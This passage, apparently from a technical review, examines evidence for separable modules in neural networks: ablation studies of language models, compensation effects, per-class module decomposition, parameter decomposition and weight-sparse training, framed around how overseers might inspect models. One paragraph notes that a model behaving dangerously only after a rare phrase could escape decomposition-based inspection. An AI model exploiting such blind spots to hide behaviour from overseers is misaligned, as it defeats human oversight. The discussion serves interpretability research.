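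They first record a network's units during two tasks and learn a transformation that converts the recorded values into new coordinates. One block of coordinates must contain enough information for the first task, another block enough for the second, and the remaining coordinates hold everything else. To test the transformation, they run the network on new trials. At every time step, they convert the units' values into the new coordinates, set one block to zero, convert the result back, and let the network continue.

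One set of networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report one of them, depending on a cue. With linear combinations, Saha and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| | Motion trials | Colour trials |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The double dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. Here the intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, which gives 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing would be right half the time, so even a perfect separation that reduced each task to guessing would score only about 0.37. Removing the remainder of the network harms both tasks, so the two functions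 share some parts as well as having separate ones.

For networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks, the results depended on the function inside each unit. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the function that turns negative values into zero, and others used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Saha and colleagues compared two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In the softplus networks, removing specialized units was enough to reach an index of 0.59. In the tanh networks, as reported earlier, the index was 0.00 for single units and 0.47 for linear combinations, while a rotation scored 0.37.

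The step from 0.37 to 0.47 is weaker evidence than the step from 0.00. The search for linear combinations started from the best rotation and kept the version that scored best on a related measure, so it had a built-in advantage. Also, 0.47 is the best result across several settings. But flexibility alone did not produce the separation. In the motion-and-colour networks, random transformations that stretched the coordinates by the same amounts scored about 0.001, and transformations trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01.

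The separation also disappeared when tasks had something in common. Saha and colleagues compared the task of choosing the stronger stimulus with two variants, one that added a delay and one that required the network to ignore some of the stimuli. Even with the best settings, the tanh networks scored 0.000 and 0.002, and the softplus networks about 0.05. One would expect this if both tasks use the same comparison. The high scores came from tasks chosen for having nothing in common, but many functions that an overseer would like to separate probably overlap.

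All these results rest on ablation, whereas those for image and language models rest on retrieval, which tests whether similar items lie close together. In one image model, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its artistic style about 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. When the researchers sorted units into blocks without mixing them, the ratio was 1.1. Most of the image models gave similar results, but style and content hardly separated in the ResNet family.

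Retrieval shows where information is, but a network may not depend on the information there. In the motion-and-colour networks, a standard method found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion, yet removing that direction lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Style and content, and syntax and meaning, could likewise be separate in the representation without being separate in what the models do.

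### Language and reasoning in large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning, and social reasoning. They chose these domains because different networks in the human brain support them, although many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a brain scanner.

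Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to the difference:

contribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the original answer rises per unit increase in the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for "The keys on the table" and 1 for "The key on the table", and each extra unit of activation raises the preference for "are" over "is" by 0.2. Its estimated contribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it has no effect on the answer or if its value is the same in both versions.

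For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either set. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With sets of 2,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 457 neurons, and two tasks in different domains about 117.

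Two random sets of that size would share about two neurons, so tasks in different domains share many more top neurons than chance would produce, partly because the top neurons for most domains are concentrated in the same layers. Even within a domain, two tasks typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons. The results show a strong tendency for related tasks to share neurons, rather than a fixed set of neurons for each of the four domains.

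The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect behaviour. They selected the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values they have for the alternative version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

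| Domain of the replaced neurons | Tasks | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning carries the most weight in the average, because its 20 tasks form 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the average drop is about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between its own tasks and the others was not statistically significant. Language is the clearest case, because replacing its neurons barely affected reasoning.

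Tasks in the same domain are often worded alike, which could explain some of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. Han and colleagues therefore tried to recover the four domains from the wording alone. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, grouping tasks by their shared neurons scored 0.78, while grouping them by the best of four measures of similarity in wording or meaning scored 0.39. When the researchers controlled for similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons, though the effect was much smaller with the best measure than with the other three.

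Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that handles the language tasks but fails at most of the reasoning. The neurons it used for language were separate from the rest, but those it used for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. They conclude that the modules depend on the model being able to do the tasks. That may be so, but GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning question. Because the method traces the difference between two answers, it would detect little in GPT-2 whatever the model's structure.

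If the separation is real, it needs an explanation, since ordinary training does not reward it. Some neuroscientists explain specialization in the brain by the energy that active neurons use, and simulations by Clune and colleagues similarly produced modules by penalizing connections. Han and colleagues point out that language model training does not penalize active neurons. They suggest, without testing the idea, that interference is enough to explain the separation. A model often has to parse a sentence and reason about it at the same time, and if both used the same neurons, learning one could disrupt the other.

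### Languages and academic subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found a much sharper division between some functions and almost none between others. In three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, they compared four academic subject areas (quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) and, separately, four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code).

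They selected neurons by the size of their activation. For each neuron, they averaged the size over all the text in each domain and calculated each domain's share of the total. A neuron with averages of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has 60% of its activity in the first domain, while a neuron equally active in all four has 25% in each. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activity in one academic subject. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons exceeded 60%, depending on the model.

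The researchers then set the top 2% of neurons for each domain to zero, and compared the damage with the effect of zeroing the same number of random neurons. For the languages and code, they measured how much the model's probability for the correct next word or word piece fell. On average, zeroing a domain's own neurons cut this probability by a factor of about 6 in the smallest model and 29 in the largest. Zeroing another domain's neurons had almost no effect. The largest drop was for Chinese in the largest model, where the probability fell by a factor of more than 5,000.

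For academic subjects, the damage was far less selective. On average across subjects, removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. Removing the elementary-science neurons lowered accuracy on every subject. Yet a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the models' activations with more than 85% accuracy. Like the direction that predicted motion, the subject was easy to read from the activations, but this did not mean that the models handled each subject with separate neurons.

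The sets of neurons for different languages hardly overlapped, but this is weak evidence of separation in the models, because each neuron's shares add up to 100%, and a neuron with an unusually large share for Chinese has less left for Spanish. The sets for academic subjects hardly overlapped either, even though removing them did not separate the subjects. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built separation into their method more directly. Their algorithm sorts neurons and text samples into groups that are active together, puts every neuron in exactly one group, and favours groups of similar size. It would find separate modules in any network, so only further tests could show whether the separation is real.

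Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on 150 mathematical word problems written in English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random neurons removed | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English neurons removed | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code neurons removed | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
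| Spanish neurons removed | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese neurons removed | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

In every model, removing the code neurons lowered mathematics scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code share many neurons.

The smaller differences are mostly noise, since the standard error is about four points with 150 problems and a score near 35%. The researchers also used only one random set of neurons per model, and removing it raised the smallest model's score from 30.7% to 36.0%, which is eight more problems solved. Measuring damage from this higher score makes the damage look larger. Removing the code neurons lowered the score by 17.3 points compared with the random removal, but by only 12 compared with the intact model. The researchers mistakenly say that using the higher score makes their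 results for that model conservative.

The main result for code holds despite this problem, because the drop is large in all three models. But the problem undermines a more detailed claim by Armstrong and colleagues, that the effect of removing Chinese neurons is linked to how much Chinese mathematics each model saw in training. Compared with the random removal, the largest model solved one more problem, the smallest solved two fewer, and the middle one solved 15 fewer. The researchers also presumed what was in the training data rather than measuring it.

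### How both results can hold

Han and colleagues report modules for several kinds of reasoning, and Armstrong and colleagues report none for academic subjects. Both can be right, because one subject can use several kinds of reasoning and different subjects can use the same ones. Biology and history questions both require a model to understand English, recall facts and choose between the options, and differ mainly in which facts they need. A physics question may combine arithmetic, physical intuition and recall. Even if a model had perfectly separate modules for language, arithmetic and physical reasoning, most academic subjects would use several of them, and removing the neurons most active in one subject would harm the others too. Jonas and Kording had the same problem when they used whole games to study a chip.

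The studies also select different neurons. A neuron might be equally active on average in all four subjects, but have a value on addition problems that depends on the last digit of the answer. Armstrong and colleagues' method would give it a share of 25% for each subject and not select it. Han and colleagues' method would rank it highly for arithmetic, because its value differs between 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 and affects the answer. Another neuron might be active for all Chinese text and nearly silent otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues' method would select it, but Han and colleagues' method might miss it when comparing two Chinese questions, because the neuron has the same value for both.

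Model size may also matter. The largest model in Armstrong and colleagues' study has 7 billion parameters, and the smallest in the other study has 24 billion. Larger models might separate kinds of reasoning more clearly because they are better at them. But the studies share no models, so the effects of size and method are impossible to tell apart. Running both methods on the same models and tasks would distinguish them. Both studies also used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are much less capable than the best current ones.

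Armstrong and colleagues propose that models form separate sets of neurons "where and only where" the training data was already divided by its vocabulary and script. Chinese and Spanish text have few words in common, so training on one rarely adjusts the neurons used for the other. This is plausible for languages, but "only" is harder to defend. The physical and social reasoning tasks were both in ordinary English, yet when Han and colleagues replaced the neurons for physical reasoning, accuracy on other physical tasks fell about four times as much as on tasks in other domains. That ratio is not far above the 2.4 for academic subjects and much less than the 44 for language. In these models, separation seems to be a matter of degree, strongest for languages and grammar and weakest for subjects taught in the same language.

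### Whether top neurons contain a function

Even a large, selective drop in accuracy does not show that the removed neurons contain a function. A blown fuse can put out only the kitchen light, but the fuse doesn't produce the light. If a module contains a function, the function should also disappear almost completely when the module is removed, and the module should be able to perform it with little help from the rest of the network.

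Han and colleagues repeated their ablations in one model, varying the number of neurons they ablated. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with each domain counted equally.

| Neurons replaced | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

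The top neurons are highly specific to their domain, but replacing them leaves most of the ability intact. Some of it would survive anyway, because the researchers chose the neurons using a different task. Replacing more neurons does more damage, and an increasing share of it falls on other domains. The overlap between tasks' top neurons also becomes less domain-specific as more neurons are included. With the top 0.05% of neurons, tasks in the same domain overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains, but with the top 5% the ratio is only 1.4. Some of that decline is a mathematical effect of comparing larger sets. The models seem to have a small core of specialized neurons for each domain and many other neurons that serve several domains.

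An overseer who removed only the core of an ability would therefore leave much of it behind, while removing enough neurons to eliminate it would damage other abilities. This trade-off looks much milder for languages. In Armstrong and colleagues' largest model, removing 0.5% of the neurons caused about two thirds of the maximum damage to Chinese. But these neurons may do something narrower than understand Chinese, because the neurons for Spanish and Chinese are concentrated in the final layers, where the model turns its results into words.

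The figures also depend on how the neurons are disabled. Han and colleagues replaced activations with values from a question that has a different answer, which gives the model false information instead of just removing information. In the payroll program, this would be like sending the tax part another employee's tax code instead of a blank. In one model, replacing the formal-reasoning neurons' values this way lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 percentage points, compared with 6.2 points when the same neurons were set to zero and 8.0 when they were set to their average. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9, 3.7 and 1.8 points. All three methods did more damage within the domain than outside it, so the finding that related tasks depend on related neurons is robust. But the large headline drops measure how much false values in those neurons can mislead the model, and most of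 the ability survives without the neurons' normal contribution.

Neither study tested whether the selected neurons could do a task on their own. Masks come closer to testing this because they switch off everything outside the subnetwork, but they may find a subnetwork that the full model does not use. To show that a function is contained in a set of neurons or weights, a study would have to test both whether that set can do the task alone and whether the full model uses it.

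### Compensation after ablation

Abilities may also survive an ablation because other parts of the network take over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single attention layers in a language model and found that later layers often changed their output in a way that partly compensated for the loss. The later layers' weights stay the same, but their outputs change because the ablation changes their inputs.

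Suppose an attention layer adds 4 points to the score of the correct answer, and a later layer adds 1. When a researcher disables the attention layer, the later layer adds 3 instead. The total falls from 5 to 3, so the researcher might conclude that the attention layer supplies 40% of the score, although it normally supplies 80%. If the later layer compensated fully, the attention layer would look irrelevant.

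Transformers can partly compensate for an ablation without a backup part, because they repeatedly rescale their internal list of numbers to a standard overall size. For example, a list with two entries, 4 and 3, has a length of 5, so rescaling it to a length of 1 gives 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose the first entry supports the correct answer and an ablation halves it. The list becomes 2 and 3, with a length of about 3.6, and the first entry becomes 0.55 after rescaling, which is only 31% lower than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified this rescaling as one of several causes of compensation. They found that compensation was imperfect and varied greatly from one input to another.

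McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't needed to produce backups. Dropout would otherwise be an obvious explanation, because it rewards networks that still work when some units are missing.

Compensation makes a small drop in accuracy hard to interpret. This matters for double dissociations, which are used as evidence that functions are separate and require each ablation to spare one function. Suppose that parts A and B both serve arithmetic and grammar, but the network has backups for A's role in grammar and B's role in arithmetic. Disabling A will then harm only arithmetic and disabling B will harm only grammar, so A and B will look like separate modules even though each normally serves both functions. Han and colleagues' average drop of 2.5 points in other domains could therefore understate how much the domains share. Compensation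 could also hide damage within a domain, which may be one reason why setting neurons to zero did much less harm than giving them false values. Their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

Researchers can measure a part's direct contribution by disabling it while holding later layers at their original values so they cannot react. They can also disable a part together with its suspected backups, as Thompson did when he held a whole corner of his circuit constant because no single cell there seemed to matter. This second method requires knowing where the backups are. Removing larger and larger sets of neurons would eventually include the backups, but would also remove neurons that other functions need.

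## Decomposing a network after training

The ablation studies in the previous section removed selected parts of a network and left the rest unexplained. Other researchers try to divide a whole trained network into parts that engineers could reuse, replace or edit without retraining it. Some split a classifier into one module for each class. Others try to write the network's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any given input.

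### One module per class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, started with small networks that sort pictures into ten classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Their method turns each network into ten modules, one for each class. Each module takes the same picture as the original network and outputs yes or no for its class.

To make the module for the digit 3, the method runs pictures of 3s through the network and deletes the connections of units that output zero, stopping before the network becomes too sparse. The remaining network classifies every picture as a 3, because the connections that led to other answers are gone. Pan and Rajan compare this to deleting a condition and one of its branches from a program, so that the other branch always runs. The method therefore runs some pictures of other digits and restores the connections that matter most for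 them. Finally, it merges the other nine outputs into a single "not 3" output.

To classify a new picture, the system runs all ten modules in parallel. If exactly one module outputs yes, the system assigns that module's class. Otherwise, it assigns the class of the module with the highest confidence.

Pan and Rajan decomposed 16 networks with one to four hidden layers of 49 units, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.01 percentage points. It changed by less than 0.2 points in thirteen networks, fell by 1.6 and 2.1 points in two, and rose by 3.5 points in one. Excluding the network that gained 3.5 points, the average loss was 0.24 points.

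However, the modules overlapped heavily. Pan and Rajan measured the overlap between two modules as the share of their combined weights that both contain, and it averaged just over half. With that overlap, two modules of equal size have about 70% of their weights in common. One variant of the method cut the overlap to below 10% in most of the networks, but average accuracy fell to 23%. Only two networks stayed above 25% accuracy with this variant, and their modules still overlapped by 45% and 54%.

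### What reuse and replacement cost

Two modules from the same network can form a two-class classifier. On average, these classifiers did as well as networks that Pan and Rajan trained from scratch on the same two classes, but some did much worse. The one built from the shirt and T-shirt modules was right only 52% of the time, little better than guessing, while a network trained from scratch was right 85% of the time.

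Modules from different networks worked together less well. Pairing a digit module with a letter module lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, and pairing a digit module with a Japanese character module lowered it by 8.3. Almost half of the digit-and-letter loss came from the ten pairs, out of 100, whose classes had the same position in their original lists, such as 3 and D. These pairs averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 99% for newly trained networks. A character's position in a list is unrelated to its shape, so part of the loss may come from how the method labels and combines modules.

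Replacing a module can repair a network if a better module exists. Pan and Rajan trained a network to recognize digits using 500 pictures of 5s and 6,000 of each other digit. Replacing its module for 5 with one from another network raised overall accuracy from 96.8% to 98.7%. In 40 routine replacements, which put modules from larger networks into smaller ones, accuracy rose in ten cases but fell by 0.8 points on average.

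In a second paper, *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), Pan and Rajan extended the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. These networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so deleting a weight for one unit deletes it for every unit that shares it. The extended method keeps the weights and records which units to ignore in each module. Decomposition lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and reusing modules from different datasets lowered it by 7.6.

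Pan and Rajan's motivating example was Google Photos, which had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google responded by suppressing the label. Pan and Rajan note that removing a gorilla module would not correct the classification either, and that replacing the module requires another network that classifies such pictures correctly. Even then, the new module may not fit, and *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) points out that inserting a module into a different network layer by layer takes extra work. Instead, one can run the module beside the weak network and overwrite that network's score for one class.

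*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) extended the approach to networks that process sequences and reported a very small loss of accuracy. According to the research group's own summary, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), the approach lets a translation network gain a new language by adding a module instead of retraining.

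### Separate modules or shared weights

Researchers disagree about whether modules should overlap. Pan and Rajan tried to reduce the overlap, whereas Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki tried to increase it in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021). They learned a mask for each class and added a penalty that made the masks more alike, so that any selection of modules would fit into a small network. This saves memory, but changing a shared weight to correct one class can disturb the others.

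Accuracy alone does not reveal such coupling. It can also miss changes in behaviour on borderline inputs, which would get a different answer if altered slightly. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, therefore set three conditions for a successful decomposition. The modules together must agree with the original network on at least 90% of borderline inputs, no two modules may overlap by more than 50%, and each must be at least 30% smaller than the original.

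A small language model that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories met all three conditions, with 5% disagreement and at most 36% overlap. The same kind of model failed on news articles, with 21% disagreement, and the divided versions of two image networks also disagreed with the originals too often. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models largely keep their borderline behaviour when divided, but this rests on one success in two language tasks. Another method, which removed less important weights, had only 1% disagreement on the encyclopedia task because it gave every class nearly the same subnetwork, with 99% overlap.

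All these methods divide a network by the answers it gives and reveal little about how it works inside. Dividing the payroll program this way would produce a trimmed copy of the whole program for each employee, instead of separating the tax calculation from the printing.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition looks for parts that may contribute to many different answers. It treats each weight matrix, the table of connection strengths between two layers, as a sum of simpler matrices:

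W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It measures how strongly the incoming activations point in one direction, v, and produces a proportional output in another direction, u. There can be more subcomponents than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition.

The parts of a good decomposition must add up to the original weights (faithfulness), as few of them as possible should be needed on any one input (minimality), and each should do as little as possible (simplicity). Without the simplicity requirement, treating the whole network as a single part would satisfy the other two.

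Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and suppose that its only inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). It turns them into (3, 3) and (1, −1). One way to split W is by columns:

- Part A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 0).
- Part B has rows (0, 1) and (0, 2).

Another way is to separate the sum of the inputs from their difference:

- Part S has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5).
- Part D has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

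Both pairs add up to W, and all four parts have rank one. The table shows what each part contributes to the output.

| Input | Part A | Part B | Part S | Part D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

The column split into A and B needs both parts on each input, while the split into S and D needs only one, so minimality favours S and D. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, minimality would favour A and B. The best decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

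### Random masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in June 2025, finds such parts by gradient descent. A small helper network estimates the causal importance gₖ(x) of each subcomponent k on each input x. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent should not affect the output, and a value of 1 means that it has to stay. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask, mₖ, between its importance and 1:

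W′(x) = Σₖ mₖ uₖvₖᵀ, where mₖ is uniform between gₖ(x) and 1

The original weights stay fixed while training adjusts the subcomponents and the helper network to reduce three main losses:

- **Faithfulness:** the squared difference between W and Σₖ uₖvₖᵀ.
- **Reconstruction:** the divergence between the network's outputs with W′(x) and with W.
- **Minimality:** Σₖ gₖ(x)ᵖ, where p is a positive number.

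A simpler test would switch off every part with an importance of zero and check the output, but a decomposition could pass it with invented parts. Suppose the inputs in the example also include (2, 0), which W turns into (4, 2) using both S and D. A decomposition could add a part F, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), and its negative, −F, and the parts would still sum to W. Since F alone also turns (2, 0) into (4, 2), F could count as the only part needed for this input, even though F and −F cancel out in the original matrix.

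If the test switches off S, D and −F, the output is still correct. But if random masks scale S and D by 0.9 and −F by 0.2, the output is (6.8, 3.4) instead of (4, 2). Masking an unneeded part causes no such error. On the input (1, 1), for example, D contributes nothing, regardless of its mask.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) point out another advantage: a subcomponent with an estimated importance of zero is still partly switched on in most random draws, so training can correct the estimate if the subcomponent does matter.

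Random draws may still miss the most damaging combinations, since 1,000 unneeded subcomponents can be on or off in 2^1,000 ways. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added adversarial masks. At each training step, gradient ascent searches for the permitted masks that change the output most, and training then adjusts the decomposition to reduce that change.

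They also added a penalty to encourage simplicity, because a single rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. The penalty for each use of a subcomponent increases with how often it is needed. With their formula, the penalty for one subcomponent needed at 100 places in a text is about 17% larger than the total for two needed at 50 places each, which favours splitting the two jobs.

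### From toy models to a language model

The earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, dates from January 2025. It selects a few components for each input by estimating each component's effect on the output. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, so the method takes a great deal of memory. Rank-one subcomponents take much less. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

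Researchers first tested both methods on toy models with known mechanisms, and the methods recovered those mechanisms, including some in superposition. Christensen and Smith then applied the stochastic version to a transformer with two layers of one attention head each. The transformer's task was to find an earlier occurrence of a marker and repeat the token that followed it, which was one of 128 symbols. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps, with one subcomponent for each of the matrices that determine which positions the heads attend to. It used 11 subcomponents for the matrix that carries the token's identity, presumably because a single direction cannot distinguish 128 symbols.

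They also decomposed GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, but used only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the targeted athlete's sport correctly but had little effect on other facts. After the edit for golf, the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the sport's most famous athlete.

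Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to decompose nearly all of a language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

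| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones fully, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Switching off the supposedly unneeded subcomponents raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, which means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 20% lower than the original does. Together, those subcomponents still contribute something.

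Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to line breaks. Two together make the model attend to the tokens just before the current one. This function is spread over several attention heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would see only part of it. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, though they present this only as a proof of concept.

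The subcomponents contain between 60 and 149 million numbers in total, depending on how they are divided among the matrices. That is two to five times as many as the weights they describe. Training also requires the helper network and a new search for adversarial masks at every step. The largest language model in the previous section has about 1,800 times as many parameters as this one. Christensen and Smith say it is an open question whether the approach will scale to larger models.

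### Activations and weights

Sparse autoencoders decompose a network's activations instead of its weights. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few of those directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers were using the method on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. A sparse autoencoder can show that a model represents golf at some point in a sentence, but not which weights put that information there. Transcoders, a related method, approximate a layer's calculation. But Bushnaq and colleagues object that the approximation has a different form from the original layer, so it is hard to turn into a precise edit of the weights.

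Activation methods also have a problem called feature splitting. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature such as "sport" may divide into "golf", "basketball" and so on, so the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 directions and found that nearly all directions were in use at both sizes. But when they varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use each time.

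In other respects, the two approaches performed similarly. Parameter decomposition reproduced the model's behaviour with clearly fewer active parts than standard transcoders, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse in tests that differed from their training. The researchers also asked a language model to pick out the one text in a group that did not activate a given part. The language model did about as well for subcomponents as for standard transcoders, but only when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

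### Whether the parts are the network's own

Infinitely many decompositions add up to the same weights. In the small example, A and B are as faithful as S and D, and which pair is more minimal depends on the inputs someone specifies. The method might therefore find a convenient description of the network that does not match how the network works.

The outcome of such a search can depend heavily on where it starts. Lee and colleagues divided the same encyclopedia classifier twice with the same method, changing only the starting values of the masks. The maximum overlap between any two modules was 36% with uniform values and 92% with values based on the size of the weights. Christensen and Smith warn that when a decomposition covers only a few examples, training can use the many unneeded subcomponents to build a new, smaller calculation that gives the right outputs but was never part of the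 original model. They reduced this risk by replacing only some of the layers at a time, so that each decomposed layer had to work alongside original ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that few decompositions can meet all their requirements at once. If the parts add up to the weights, only a few are needed on each input, and the rest can be removed in any combination, they consider the parts strong candidates for the network's own mechanisms. They add that this assumes such mechanisms exist in networks more complicated than toy models.

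The toy models provide the most direct support, because researchers knew the right answer in advance. But a language model may lack the clear mechanisms that toy models have. The stable number of subcomponents is evidence against arbitrary splitting, but the 7,000 subcomponents found in one run could point in different directions from the 7,000 found in another. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the subcomponents themselves between runs.

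Successful interventions are good evidence that a part has a real effect. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the main subcomponent behind attention to recent tokens, that attention fell sharply, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix hardly changed it. But a different decomposition could offer equally predictable edits, since someone who knows W can predict the effect of removing A just as well as the effect of removing S.

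The decomposition also only partly meets the requirement that the rest be removable in any combination. With the worst masks found in a 20-step search, the divergence from the original model's output was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to searches of this length. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but there is no agreed limit, so it is unclear how much failure should count against a decomposition.

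Because the decomposition depends on data, it could also miss weights that matter for oversight. A subcomponent counted as in use only if its average importance exceeded one in a million. If a model behaved dangerously only after one rare phrase, the weights responsible could fall below that threshold or remain in the small difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights. The decomposition would still reproduce the model's behavior on ordinary text well.

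Even with an accurate decomposition, an overseer would still have to work out how about 200 subcomponents interact at each token, and which groups of them have an interface narrow enough to test separately. A subcomponent is much smaller than a module, closer to a line of code than to the tax part of the payroll program. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group subcomponents into larger components but rarely used it, because most subcomponents were already interpretable on their own.

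## Training networks to have separable parts

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's functions apart, which is one reason finished networks are so hard to divide. To separate the functions, some researchers force most of the network's weights to be zero during training, so that each unit connects to only a few others. Other researchers divide the network into experts and train the router to send related text to the same group of experts.

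### Sparse weights

In the evolved retina networks described earlier, a penalty on connections produced modules. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead set a strict limit on connections in transformers trained to predict Python code. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share kept falls during training from 100% to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that level, a matrix between two layers of 1,000 units would keep 1,000 of its million weights, or one per unit on average.

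Mixing requires more connections. The mixed two-unit network described earlier needs eight non-zero weights to copy its inputs, while the separate network needs four. In a larger network, if one concept is spread over ten units, every later unit that uses the concept may need ten connections. When connections are limited, a network does better if it stores the concept in one place.

### Circuits in sparse models

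Gao and colleagues checked whether functions had separated by looking for circuits, which are small sets of nodes and edges that can do one task. A node is either a neuron, a number computed inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the transformer's shared list of numbers. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one entry of the list and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

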